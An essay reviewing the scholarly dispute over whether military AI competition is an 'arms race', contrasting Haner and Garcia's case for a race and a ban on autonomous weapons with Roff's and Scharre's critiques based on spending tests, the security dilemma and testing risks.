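# Justin Haner's Arms-Race Account of Military AI and Its Critics

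## Autonomous weapons and the meaning of "arms race"

Scholars of international security disagree over whether the competition between states to put artificial intelligence to military use should be called an "AI arms race". One camp holds that the great powers are racing to build weapons that choose their own targets, and wants a ban. The other accepts that the competition carries serious risks, but denies that it is an arms race and thinks that calling it one adds to the danger.

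In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019), the political scientists Justin Haner and Denise Garcia argued that there is a race and named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors. Heather Roff had argued against the label a few months earlier, and Paul Scharre did so in 2021. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of their disagreement depends on what "autonomous weapon" and "arms race" mean, and neither term has an agreed definition.

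### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The US Defense Department uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the revised directive covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." That includes weapons that operators supervise and can override, as long as the weapon needs no further input to pick a target and fire.

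The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classifies autonomous weapons by the human's role, not the machine's sophistication. A guided missile that steers itself to a target the pilot has chosen is only semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance, because a person is "in the loop." When a person is "on the loop," the weapon chooses its target and the operator can stop it. When the person is "out of the loop," nobody intervenes after activation.

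Warships have carried weapons with a limited form of this autonomy for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun, the last defense against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defenses. The Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) says that Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. But it fires only at threats close to the ship, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, and it does not roam in search of targets. The earlier wording of the Department of Defense's directive permitted this use, letting supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed vessels and bases against sudden or massed attack, but barred them from selecting people as targets.

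Other cases are harder to classify because the same machine can fall on either side of the line. One example in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognize and track targets and carry out an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. A change in operating procedure alone would turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon some twenty years before the Pentagon wrote it. These ambiguities make autonomous weapons difficult to count, and showing that states are racing to build them requires some kind of count.

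Much military AI is not weaponry. Armed forces also want AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and office work. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a trial of AI to help classify and handle sensitive documents (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). A state could spend heavily on such software without adding to its arsenal.

Targeting software falls between the two. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, even though the decision to strike is shifting to software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would count such software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without a human operator. The question is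 current for the US government because the White House ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. On Bondar and Mande's definition, a state could acquire a new autonomous weapon through a software update, which would not show up in a count of its drones.

### The four authors

Haner was a US Army infantry officer from 2012 to 2016, reaching the rank of captain. In South Korea he led a rapid-response unit of 44 American and Korean soldiers stationed 16 miles south of the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. He earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in 2023 and was a research fellow at Brown University from 2024 to 2026. The article with Garcia is his only publication on military AI. His other journal article, also listed in the Watson Institute's *Justin Haner*, is about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use for cyberattacks.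 He has otherwise worked on whether treaties make war less likely, and he campaigns for United Nations reform.

Haner was still a doctoral candidate when Haner and Garcia published. Garcia holds a doctorate in international relations and international law.

Roff published her objection, "The Frame Problem," in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on April 29, 2019. Later skeptics referred to it, and Scharre (2021) begins his argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* by quoting it. Scharre was then vice president and director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had already written a book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, and a doctoral thesis on whether such weapons make war between states more likely to break out or spread.

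### How the phrase entered public debate

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter on autonomous weapons signed by prominent AI and robotics researchers. The signatories believed an arms race had not yet begun. They wrote that the key question was whether humanity would "start a global AI arms race" or prevent one, and that a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons.

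By the spring of 2019, opponents of autonomous weapons were describing an arms race as already beginning. Writing for the same institute, Gronlund (2019) said in *State of AI* that government investments appeared to be the early stages of an AI arms race, and compared it to the nuclear one. That May, Waddell (2019) reported in *Avoiding the AI weapons race* that the Dutch peace organization PAX saw "clear signs of the start" of a race.

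In 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin declared that the nation that leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world." Scharre's earlier essay *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) opens with this line. Putin was talking about leadership in AI as a whole, not just in weapons, but people who believed in an arms race could easily read him as announcing one.

Officials who wanted more money or more speed found the phrase "arms race" just as useful. Scharre gives two American examples. Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, was asking for more investment when he said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it." Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the US Air Force, warned in 2020 about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China." Campaigners who wanted to stop a race and officials who worried about losing one were both using what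 the critics call the arms-race framing, which describes competition between states over AI as an arms race.

Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, tried to measure this kind of talk in *Mainframes* (2020). They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a contest, and sorted the descriptions by purpose. Most served to explain the state of the world, while a growing share served to spur action or to criticize the framing. The people most often associated with spurring action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. The contest language became more common in absolute terms but peaked in 2015 as a share of all AI coverage. The search also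 counted phrases such as a "battle for talent" between companies, so the results reflect competitive language in general more than belief in a race to build weapons.

### Wallace's test

Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly than headline writers do. The strictest definition in this dispute is that of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who asked in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) whether arms races make serious disputes between major powers more likely to end in war. To answer that, he had to separate a race from the ordinary business of keeping up an army. His conditions, as Scharre reports them, are these:

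- Two or more states take part, and their capabilities are "roughly comparable." A great power arming against a weak neighbor would not qualify.
- Their foreign and defense policies are heavily interdependent. Two states that happen to rearm in the same years, each against somebody else, are not racing each other.
- Their military outlays grow at abnormal rates, and do so simultaneously.
- The rivalry causes the growth. Wallace ruled out growth from "domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry," which would exclude, say, a government that orders warships to keep its shipyards open.

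Wallace defined "abnormal" growth in military spending against a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation. In an arms race, growth is above 10 percent and may reach 20 to 25 percent. A military budget that grows by 4.5 percent a year takes almost sixteen years to double, compared with a little over seven years at 10 percent and about three at 25 percent. A state whose spending grows by 7 percent a year is above the norm but below the threshold for an arms race.

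Wallace's arithmetic builds in the requirement that both sides grow at once. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending over time, took the rate of increase for each party to a dispute, and multiplied the two rates. If two rivals each raise spending by 12 percent a year, the product is 144. If one raises it by 20 percent and the other by 4, the average is still 12, but the product falls to 80, so a more one-sided buildup scores lower.

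Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. Critics replied that both his index and his sample of disputes were flawed, and Sample (1997) set out to resolve the controversy in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. That controversy is mainly about whether arms races lead to war. Wallace's definition can be useful even if his count of wars is doubtful, and Scharre finds it useful enough to apply to AI.

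Because Wallace looked at military spending as a whole, a state isn't in an arms race by his definition just because it buys a new technology and modernizes its forces, even if it has a particular rival in mind. A government could scrap tanks to pay for autonomous drones and transform its army without its total military spending growing by anything near 10 percent.

Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none. In Scharre's reading of the literature, their definitions tend to include a rapid increase above normal levels in either defense spending or military forces, so a rapid increase in weapons might qualify even without one in spending. Huntington (1987) describes a race as a situation in which the military preparations of two states are "intimately and directly interrelated," but he doesn't specify a growth rate. Two states that respond to each other's drone programs could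 fit his description and still fall far short of Wallace's threshold.

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic arms race. Around 1900 Germany set out to build a battle fleet that could challenge the Royal Navy. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other warship, and Germany began building ships of the same type. In 1909 the British government, alarmed by the pace of German construction, decided to build eight more of these ships in a single year's program. Both rivals were industrial great powers, each planned its fleet with the other's in mind, and costs rose on both sides. Observers could also count the battleships, which they can't do with software. The race was over one class of weapon, which is how most people picture an arms race, whereas Wallace's measure covers all military spending.

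### The security dilemma

States can endanger one another without any of this. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, gave the standard account in 1978. He wrote, in a passage Scharre quotes, that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer "decrease the security of others." Scholars call this the security dilemma. For example, a state buys better missiles because it fears attack. Its neighbor cannot be sure that the missiles are for defense, so it plans for the worst and buys its own. The first state may then have spent the money without becoming any safer.

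Jervis's definition does not make clear why making a rival less secure should be bad. Charles Glaser, who has written on when arms races are dangerous, objected that a less secure rival may be more hesitant to attack. The danger lies in how the rival responds. Glaser argues that arming is sometimes rational even though the other side will arm in response, and that at other times a state would do better with restraint or an arms control agreement.

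An arms race is one form a security dilemma can take. The security dilemma is the broader idea because it requires neither abnormal growth in military spending nor rough equality between rivals, and the harm can come from the kind of weapon states adopt as well as the quantity. Scharre's example is poison gas. Germany pursued chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared what France was developing. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

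American officials have reasoned in much the same way about autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said that the United States may be compelled to develop these weapons if its competitors choose to. A government can reach that conclusion while its defense budget stays flat.

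## Haner and Garcia's case that an arms race is under way

Haner and Garcia published their article in the journal *Global Policy* in September 2019. They believed that governments were spending heavily on autonomous weapons with little public discussion, and that the United Nations had done little about the problem in the previous five years. Haner had been collecting material for about a year. Haner's CV lists a conference paper on lethal AI in summer 2018 and research assistant work in 2018 and 2019 compiling data on autonomous weapons.

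### How they ranked the competitors

Haner and Garcia ranked the competitors by three criteria, according to a Spanish-language summary of their article that Laura Díaz wrote for Mexico's national university, UNAM, in 2021. They looked for specific attempts to develop autonomous weapons, a record of building advanced automated weapons, and expertise in AI software. The criteria complement one another because wanting autonomous weapons and being able to build them don't always go together. Díaz mentions no formula for combining the criteria, so the ranking is best read as a judgment. The figures and forecasts behind it are now at least seven years old.

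Haner and Garcia put the United States first. Its defense budget was larger than those of China, Russia, South Korea and the 28 countries then in the EU combined, and autonomy had been a key part of its security strategy since 2012. It also had the most AI companies and the most AI patents. In Díaz's summary, American investment in autonomous weapons rose from $4 billion by 2010 to $18 billion by 2020. Haner and Garcia expected world spending on military AI and autonomous weapons to reach only $16 billion to $18 billion by 2025, so the two totals must measure different things, perhaps several years of American investment and one year of world spending. America's weakness was public and corporate reluctance, as only 25 percent of Americans trusted AI and some technology companies refused to develop it for the military.

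China, the rising competitor, had a military budget of about $250 billion a year, planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, and could press private companies to hand their technology to the state. About 70 percent of its population approved of AI. From 2013 to 2018, Chinese AI projects attracted around 60 percent of the world's AI funding, more than twice as much as American projects. But China had only a fifth as much AI talent as the United States or Europe.

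Haner and Garcia included Russia on their list mostly because of its intentions. Besides Putin's remark about ruling the world, they cited Russia's plan to make 30 percent of its combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2030, and its unwillingness to accept international rules on autonomous weapons. But Russia's military spending on AI was only about $12.5 million, and sanctions may have limited its defense budget.

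Haner and Garcia considered South Korea the world leader in autonomous sentry guns, although it spent $41 billion a year on defense and had a little over 2,000 AI experts. It had the highest concentration of robots in the world, and slowing population growth gave it a reason to want more, since it was running short of soldiers and factory workers. Koreans were comfortable with robots, although only 17 percent trusted AI. The main example was the Super aEgis II, a long-range gun turret from the Korean company DoDAAM that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar had bought it.

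The Super aEgis II, Haner and Garcia's best example of an autonomous weapon already in service, can attack by itself. But according to StrategyPage (2020), a distant operator in a building or bunker normally controls it, handling several guns at once. Used that way, it counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The fifth competitor is the European Union, which isn't a state. Haner and Garcia argued that it could become the dominant actor in the race if its members pooled their expertise through the new European Defence Fund, which pays for weapons research and development. Together the members had the world's second-largest defense budget, at $281 billion, and 233,000 AI patents. But they disagreed about how to use these resources. France, Germany, Sweden, Italy and the United Kingdom were developing military robots, while Austria had joined the campaign to ban killer robots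 and many other members were undecided.

European dominance was unlikely even then. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Washington think tank, had observed a month earlier that Europe was paying less attention to military AI than the United States, China or Russia. The European Union's regulation then barred the fund from paying for the most direct route to dominance, lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and strike people. A weapon that offers human control as an option would apparently still qualify. The regulation also requires most projects to involve at least three organizations from three countries, the kind of pooling Haner and Garcia hoped for, but it exempts disruptive technologies.

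The software comparisons are the least reliable part of the ranking. In Díaz's summary, the United States and the EU each rank first in both AI publications and number of AI researchers, yet China published twice as many AI papers from 2011 to 2015. Different years and databases might explain this, but then the order of the leaders depends on the measure chosen. The ranking also depends on which competitors are included. Waddell's report on the PAX study, from the same year, listed seven leading countries, counting Britain and France separately and including Israel. Haner and Garcia left Israel out, although it had built the Harpy by the early 1990s and so would seem to pass the hardware test.

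### The harms they expected

Haner and Garcia expected autonomous weapons to become cheap because production costs were falling and because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armed groups as well as states could then build them, and the more actors had them, the harder it would be to hold anyone accountable for an attack. The Houthis in Yemen, Islamic State and Boko Haram had already adapted drones for terrorism. Autonomy would appeal to such groups because it makes attacks more precise and attackers harder to catch. Defense would cost more than attack, since defensive systems must reliably tell a threat from everything else. The three groups' use of drones shows that armed groups readily take up cheap ones, but not that any had a weapon that chose its own targets.

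Authoritarian rulers would gain in another way. Haner and Garcia wrote that about 70 Chinese cities were using social credit systems to shape people's behavior, and that China had held more than 30 meetings with other countries about tools for monitoring and controlling public opinion. Robot soldiers could strengthen such governments further, presumably because rulers would not have to worry about troops refusing to fire on a crowd. Most of this evidence concerns surveillance, though, which a treaty against autonomous weapons would not restrict.

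The claim that these weapons would "undermine democratic peace" refers to the finding that democracies have almost never fought each other since at least 1815. One explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will be very cautious about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, asked what happens to this caution when machines do the fighting. Voters will accept heavy losses in a war for national survival, but they are much less tolerant of losses in a "war of choice," such as a humanitarian intervention, where each death reduces support for the government. A government that can send machines loses much less support, and may go to war where it would otherwise have held back. So the concern for soldiers' lives that restrains democracies also makes unmanned weapons attractive to them. Of the 34 countries that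 held medium or heavy drones in 2011, 24 were democracies.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that weapons that use machine learning make an offensive war politically easier because fewer soldiers die. This is plausible, but it supports a narrower claim than the end of the democratic peace. Sauer and Schörnig expected democracies to become more aggressive toward non-democracies, and their mechanism gives democracies no particular reason to start fighting each other.

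The size of the effect is also uncertain. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, but none of these effects is certain. The author also examined whether robots would make the Russian public more willing to support a military intervention, and found no significant effect. Russia is not a democracy, so this result may not apply to the democracies that Sauer and Schörnig had in mind.

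Weapons that use AI may also not work as intended. Haner and Garcia cited a forecast that 85 percent of AI projects would contain errors caused by the algorithm or its programmers' biases. If a military connects a weapon to face recognition software that is worse at telling members of minority groups apart, a false match can kill someone. Enemies could also hack the weapon, or it could act in ways its programmers never predicted. The 85 percent figure covers AI projects in general, so it is weak evidence about weapons that a military has tested before use. But even simpler machines can fail when soldiers need them. StrategyPage reported that during a border incident with North Korea in 2020, South Korean soldiers tried to use a remote-controlled machine gun but couldn't because of a "system problem."

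### A ban with Europe in the lead

Haner and Garcia wanted a public debate about lethal autonomous weapons, and then a ban. Sixty-one percent of citizens polled across more than 20 countries opposed the weapons, and at least 28 states had called for a ban. France, Germany and other advanced economies instead favored a code of conduct that would keep the weapons within existing international law. Haner and Garcia did not expect the United States to act under its "America First" policy, so they thought the EU should lead in writing global rules.

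That makes the EU both the possible winner of the race and the leader of the effort to stop it. The two roles may be compatible, since a promise not to build a weapon means more from someone who could build it. But the EU would first have had to persuade the member states that were developing military robots. Governments had still not agreed on a ban by August 2026, when the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for one, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

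### Whether the evidence shows a race

Haner and Garcia used "arms race" as a warning, but people in Washington now often use it as a call to win. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame says many national security elites believe the race "is afoot and must be won," and cites Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance." In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that people who want the military to adopt AI faster use a supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards, which is the reverse of what Haner and Garcia wanted.

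Both uses of the phrase depend on there being a race, but the article's evidence for one is indirect. Intent, investment and capability show that a state is preparing to build weapons, but a race also requires states to react to one another. Evidence of such a reaction might be a budget that jumps after a rival's test, or a planning document in which a state cites a rival's program to justify its own. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, describe a more dangerous reaction, in which states feel threatened by a rival's new weapon and rush to deploy their own without enough testing.

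The five profiles contain little of this. Haner and Garcia say South Korea is motivated by a shortage of people, and its most obvious enemy, North Korea, isn't among the competitors. The United States is allied with South Korea and with most members of the EU, which puts three of the five competitors largely on the same side. Most of the figures measure spending or skill at one moment, not growth. The growth they do show can be modest. The EU's expected increase of $8 billion on a defense budget of $281 billion is under 3 percent, which is below even the ordinary growth in Wallace's test. A race is most plausible between the United States and China, since both were investing heavily and each had reason to watch the other. But the numbers would look the same if each had simply decided that AI was useful.

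A seven-page article could hardly have traced every program to its origins, and most of the harms it predicts don't depend on whether governments built these weapons in response to each other. Cheap killer robots, for example, would help terrorists either way. So someone could reject the label "arms race" and still accept most of the case for a ban.

### Garcia's later work

Garcia soon became more tentative about whether a race had begun. In *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, Garcia (2021) responded to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government commission that had urged the country to "embrace the AI competition." She warned that its recommendations "could lead to an AI arms race" and asked President Biden to avert one, which implies that it had not yet started. She wrote that similar thinking in the Cold War had produced 70,000 nuclear weapons, most of which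 were later destroyed.

In her 2023 book, *The AI Military Race*, Garcia again called for a ban on autonomous weapons and built a theory of cooperation around it. Allison Pytlak, who reviewed the book in Global Policy's *Book Review*, considered a treaty prohibiting these weapons to be Garcia's central demand. Garcia objects to letting an algorithm decide to target and kill people, but not to all military use of AI. In an interview for Northeastern Global News' *Military AI*, she said she objects partly because international law developed around human beings, and it is unclear whom a court should hold responsible when software kills someone.

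In 2019 Haner and Garcia looked to the EU for leadership. In the book Garcia relies on "transnational networked cooperation," in which governments work with scientists and campaigners on a shared problem. This requires authoritative knowledge, precautionary rules, communities of experts, advocacy networks and a sense of urgency. Her precedents include the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer. Pytlak, who once served on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found the argument sound. She also thought that events might make the book out of date, and that its focus on autonomous weapons would make it less useful to readers interested in military AI more widely.

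Haner has made no known later statement on autonomous weapons, though he gave a public talk on AI and data in November 2020 and his Watson Institute profile lists AI-enhanced weapons among his research topics. Garcia later developed the position further.

Garcia's most recent version comes closer to explaining why states would react to one another. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that AI helps armed forces process information and respond faster, which pushes their adversaries to develop similar capabilities "to avoid falling behind." Governments keep these capabilities secret, so their rivals cannot judge their intentions and assume the worst. The pressure to keep up may then lead them to deploy systems before testing them properly. This argument applies the security dilemma to AI, and mainly to decision support systems, which are software that analyzes intelligence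 and recommends actions to commanders. Garcia describes how states would react to one another but does not show that any particular country's program was a response to a rival's.

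## Roff's and Scharre's case against the arms-race framing

Scharre shares the worry Garcia expressed in 2025 that states under pressure will deploy systems before testing them properly. But Scharre, like Roff before him, denies that there is an arms race, and both argue that talk of a race adds to the danger.

### Roff's two claims

Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in "The Frame Problem" that "arms race" is the wrong description. AI is many tools, each working inside a larger system, and she proposed the label "AI +" to make that clear. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, his introduction to the same issue of the *Bulletin*, Mecklin quotes her as saying that competition over technology "is not really an arms race" when it runs through whole economies as well as warfare. That competition includes software that isn't a weapon,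 such as programs that read X-rays or detect credit card fraud.

Roff also wrote that describing the competition in military terms risks policies that "could escalate rivalry between states" and make actual conflict more likely. For example, a government that thinks of AI as an arsenal has a reason to treat a rival's progress in machine translation as a threat and respond with secrecy, trade restrictions or a bigger military program. Those measures then give the rival a real reason to respond.

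Whether the arms-race label is accurate is a separate question from whether it does harm. An inaccurate label might be harmless, and talk of a race might make a real arms race worse. But if Roff is right about the harm, the label may become accurate, because governments that act as if they were in an arms race can end up in one. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Her project published an anthology against the metaphor in June 2026, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026).

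There is little evidence that the phrase "arms race" changes policy. Griffin and Roper used it when they already wanted more money or more speed, so it may have reflected their views rather than shaped them. The CSET study counted how often writers used contest language to spur action, but did not measure whether anyone acted. To show that the framing changes policy, Roff would need an example of a policy that a government adopted because of it. But she claims only that there is a risk, which is plausible.

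Dropping the phrase "arms race" may not ease tensions, either. In the same issue of the *Bulletin*, the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak agreed that AI competition is not in itself an arms race, but she saw an "enhanced, possibly exponentially accelerated" rivalry between the United States and China. She thought that China's rise might threaten free expression and democratic government around the world. An official who read Demchak could still escalate the rivalry without calling it an arms race.

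Roff published about five months before Haner and Garcia, so she was not answering them, but her description of AI raises a problem for their evidence. Their thesis is about autonomous weapons, yet much of their ranking rests on AI patents, publications, companies and funding, which measure the economy-wide competition that Roff says is not an arms race. Counting weapons programs would avoid this objection, but it would first require a definition of autonomous weapons. Roff told the Carnegie Council (2019), a New York ethics institute, that the difference between automation and autonomy depends on how one views autonomy.

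Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal, whom CSET lists among the critics, also rejected the framing in "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race," published in *Foreign Policy* in December 2019. The phrase was still in use in April 2026, when the *New York Times* ran an article with "The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race" in its headline, according to CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026). That article was about autonomous weapons, where Roff's point about whole economies is weakest.

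### AI as a general-purpose technology

Thirteen days before Roff's article appeared, Scharre had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the arms-race narrative was a mistaken view of the risks. He made the full argument two years later in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, which, like Roff's article, begins by explaining what AI is. Scharre describes it as a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy, and so more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank.

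Scharre accepts that countries may be in a technology race and thinks the stakes are high, citing industrialization as an example. From 1830 to 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre concludes that the largest advantages from AI may come from civilian uses, since productivity growth compounds. His example also shows that a competition can end in conquest even if it didn't start as an arms race.

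"AI is not a weapon" is a good reply to people who call all competition in AI an arms race, but not to a claim about autonomous weapons. Britain and Germany had a naval arms race even though the steam turbines that drove HMS *Dreadnought* were a general-purpose technology, also used in ocean liners and power stations.

Scharre mixes the two subjects from the start. He opens with the 2015 open letter, which warned about autonomous weapons but used the words "global AI arms race," and then replies to that phrase. None of his 75 endnotes cites Haner and Garcia, so his article is not a rebuttal of theirs, although its title would suit one. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a related complaint in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in October 2026. They say that the debate over autonomous weapons and the debate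 over the safety of the most advanced AI models concern different problems, and that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous.

### The spending test

Scharre's argument about weapons rests on military spending. He grants that some pairs of states, such as the United States and China, arguably meet Wallace's conditions of rough equality and interdependent policies, but he argues that they don't meet the decisive one, abnormal growth in military spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Adding private investment would make the number much larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons, so including it would weaken the case for calling this an arms race.

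Wallace measured growth in total military spending, whereas 0.7 percent is AI's share of that spending in a single year. The share still limits how much AI could have contributed to growth. Even if the Pentagon had spent nothing on AI the year before, $5 billion would have raised its budget by only about 0.7 percent. To produce 10 percent growth alone, AI spending would have had to jump from $5 billion to $75 billion in a year. So in 2020 AI cannot have been driving an arms race as Wallace defined it, at least on the American side. Since Wallace required both rivals' spending to surge, the American figures are enough to rule out an arms race driven by AI that year.

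The figure is weaker evidence than Scharre suggests. It does not show whether the United States and China were in an arms race for other reasons, with AI as a small part of it. To settle that, he would need the growth rates of their whole defense budgets, which he does not give. The figure also reveals little about a race in one class of weapon. Research money for AI includes office software and may leave out the cost of buying a drone or missile that chooses its own targets. Spending on autonomous weapons could double every year within a flat budget, and a single year's share would not show it. Under the looser definitions, rapid growth in forces would also qualify as an arms race, but Scharre offers no count of forces. He fairly points out that nobody can count AI systems as they count ships.

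Scharre has kept using the argument. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, he put AI at about 1 percent of the American military budget and called it "not even a priority." He said much the same in an interview published in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, adding that the Pentagon's real top priority was the Joint Strike Fighter. He credited the 1 percent figure to work by Bloomberg from a couple of years before, so he may have been rounding the same earlier estimate. Five days before the 80,000 Hours interview came out, Defense One released an interview with him titled "Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race," as listed in CNAS's *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (2025).

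### A competition in speed

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, which can leave everybody worse off without any unusual spending. Pressure to decide faster is one way this can happen. He thinks people and machines would make the best decisions together, but machines alone are faster, and a military whose enemy has automated may feel it has to follow. In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, "even if they're bad."

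If both sides follow this logic, fighting could outpace human decisions, which some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity." Political leaders would then find it hard to limit a war or end one. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this might take several decades.

Scharre draws a comparison with the stock market, where firms trade in milliseconds because their competitors do. This has led to "flash crashes," in which prices lurch before anyone can intervene. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when a price moves too fast. They could impose these rules on every trader, but no regulator has authority over states at war, so states would have to agree on a pause themselves, perhaps while fighting each other.

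Scharre is willing to call this an arms race in the biologist's sense, in which species adapt to each other without either gaining, as when predators and prey both evolve to run faster. An "arms race in speed" would work the same way and might not show up in a budget. This is a large concession to his opponents, because a biological arms race consists of rivals reacting to each other, which Haner and Garcia's thesis needed and their evidence lacked. Such a race would also play out largely through autonomous weapons, on which Scharre's position is closer to Haner and Garcia's than the titles of their articles suggest.

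Scharre presents the race in speed as a possibility, however, and militaries have reasons to resist it. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), also by Scharre, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, partly because its operators did not understand what the automation was doing. After the second, commanders no longer trusted the system and gave up its speed, in effect taking it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. It is unclear whether they would do the same against an enemy with a stronger air force than Iraq's.

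### A race to the bottom on safety

The other danger Scharre sees is a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals test new systems less than they otherwise would for fear of fielding them late. AI makes this worse because it is hard to test. The JASON group, which advises the Pentagon on science, reported in 2017 that deep neural networks, the technique behind most recent AI, were immature in reliability, accountability and much else. RAND found in 2019 that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of its AI applications.

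Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. The program had planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that state and crashed, killing 19 people. The program manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

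The Osprey is an example of a military skipping tests that turned out to matter, but the pressure to skip them came from a domestic deadline, not fear of a rival. Scharre's examples of competition causing accidents are commercial: self-driving cars and Boeing's rush to beat Airbus with the 737 Max. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a hypothetical military example. He said that China's armed forces might take more risks with testing because they feel behind, although the Chinese officers he talks to are skeptical of AI and want to keep control of it.

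Scharre argues that the Pentagon can be slow at one stage of a program and reckless at another. His example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight but took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment. Militaries also tolerate accidents that would shut down a company. From 2006 to 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

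### Restraint without a ban

Most of Scharre's remedies in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* follow from the safety problem. The most important is for the Pentagon to improve its test and evaluation, the checks that establish whether a system works reliably. States should also encourage their rivals to do the same, which they could do by being open about how they test or by spending visibly on safety research, which is more convincing than a speech because it costs money. They should avoid claims of an "AI arms race," since these give other states a reason to hurry. They could also try codes of conduct, joint declarations and other confidence-building measures.

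Better testing is the most robust of these proposals because it doesn't depend on other countries. Scharre admits that Russia and China may not cooperate in good faith, but a weapon that works is worth having whatever they do. Arms-race talk is hard to give up because, as he acknowledges, urgency is the best tool officials have for moving a sluggish bureaucracy, and they don't want to describe the technology as unready.

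Scharre and Garcia disagreed most plainly about the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Garcia, who thinks competition itself is the problem, warned in 2021 that the commission's recommendations could start an arms race. Scharre held the commission up as a model that year because it urged the United States to compete while also devoting a chapter to the risks of autonomous weapons and calling for international testing standards. He thinks a state can compete hard and still shape the competition.

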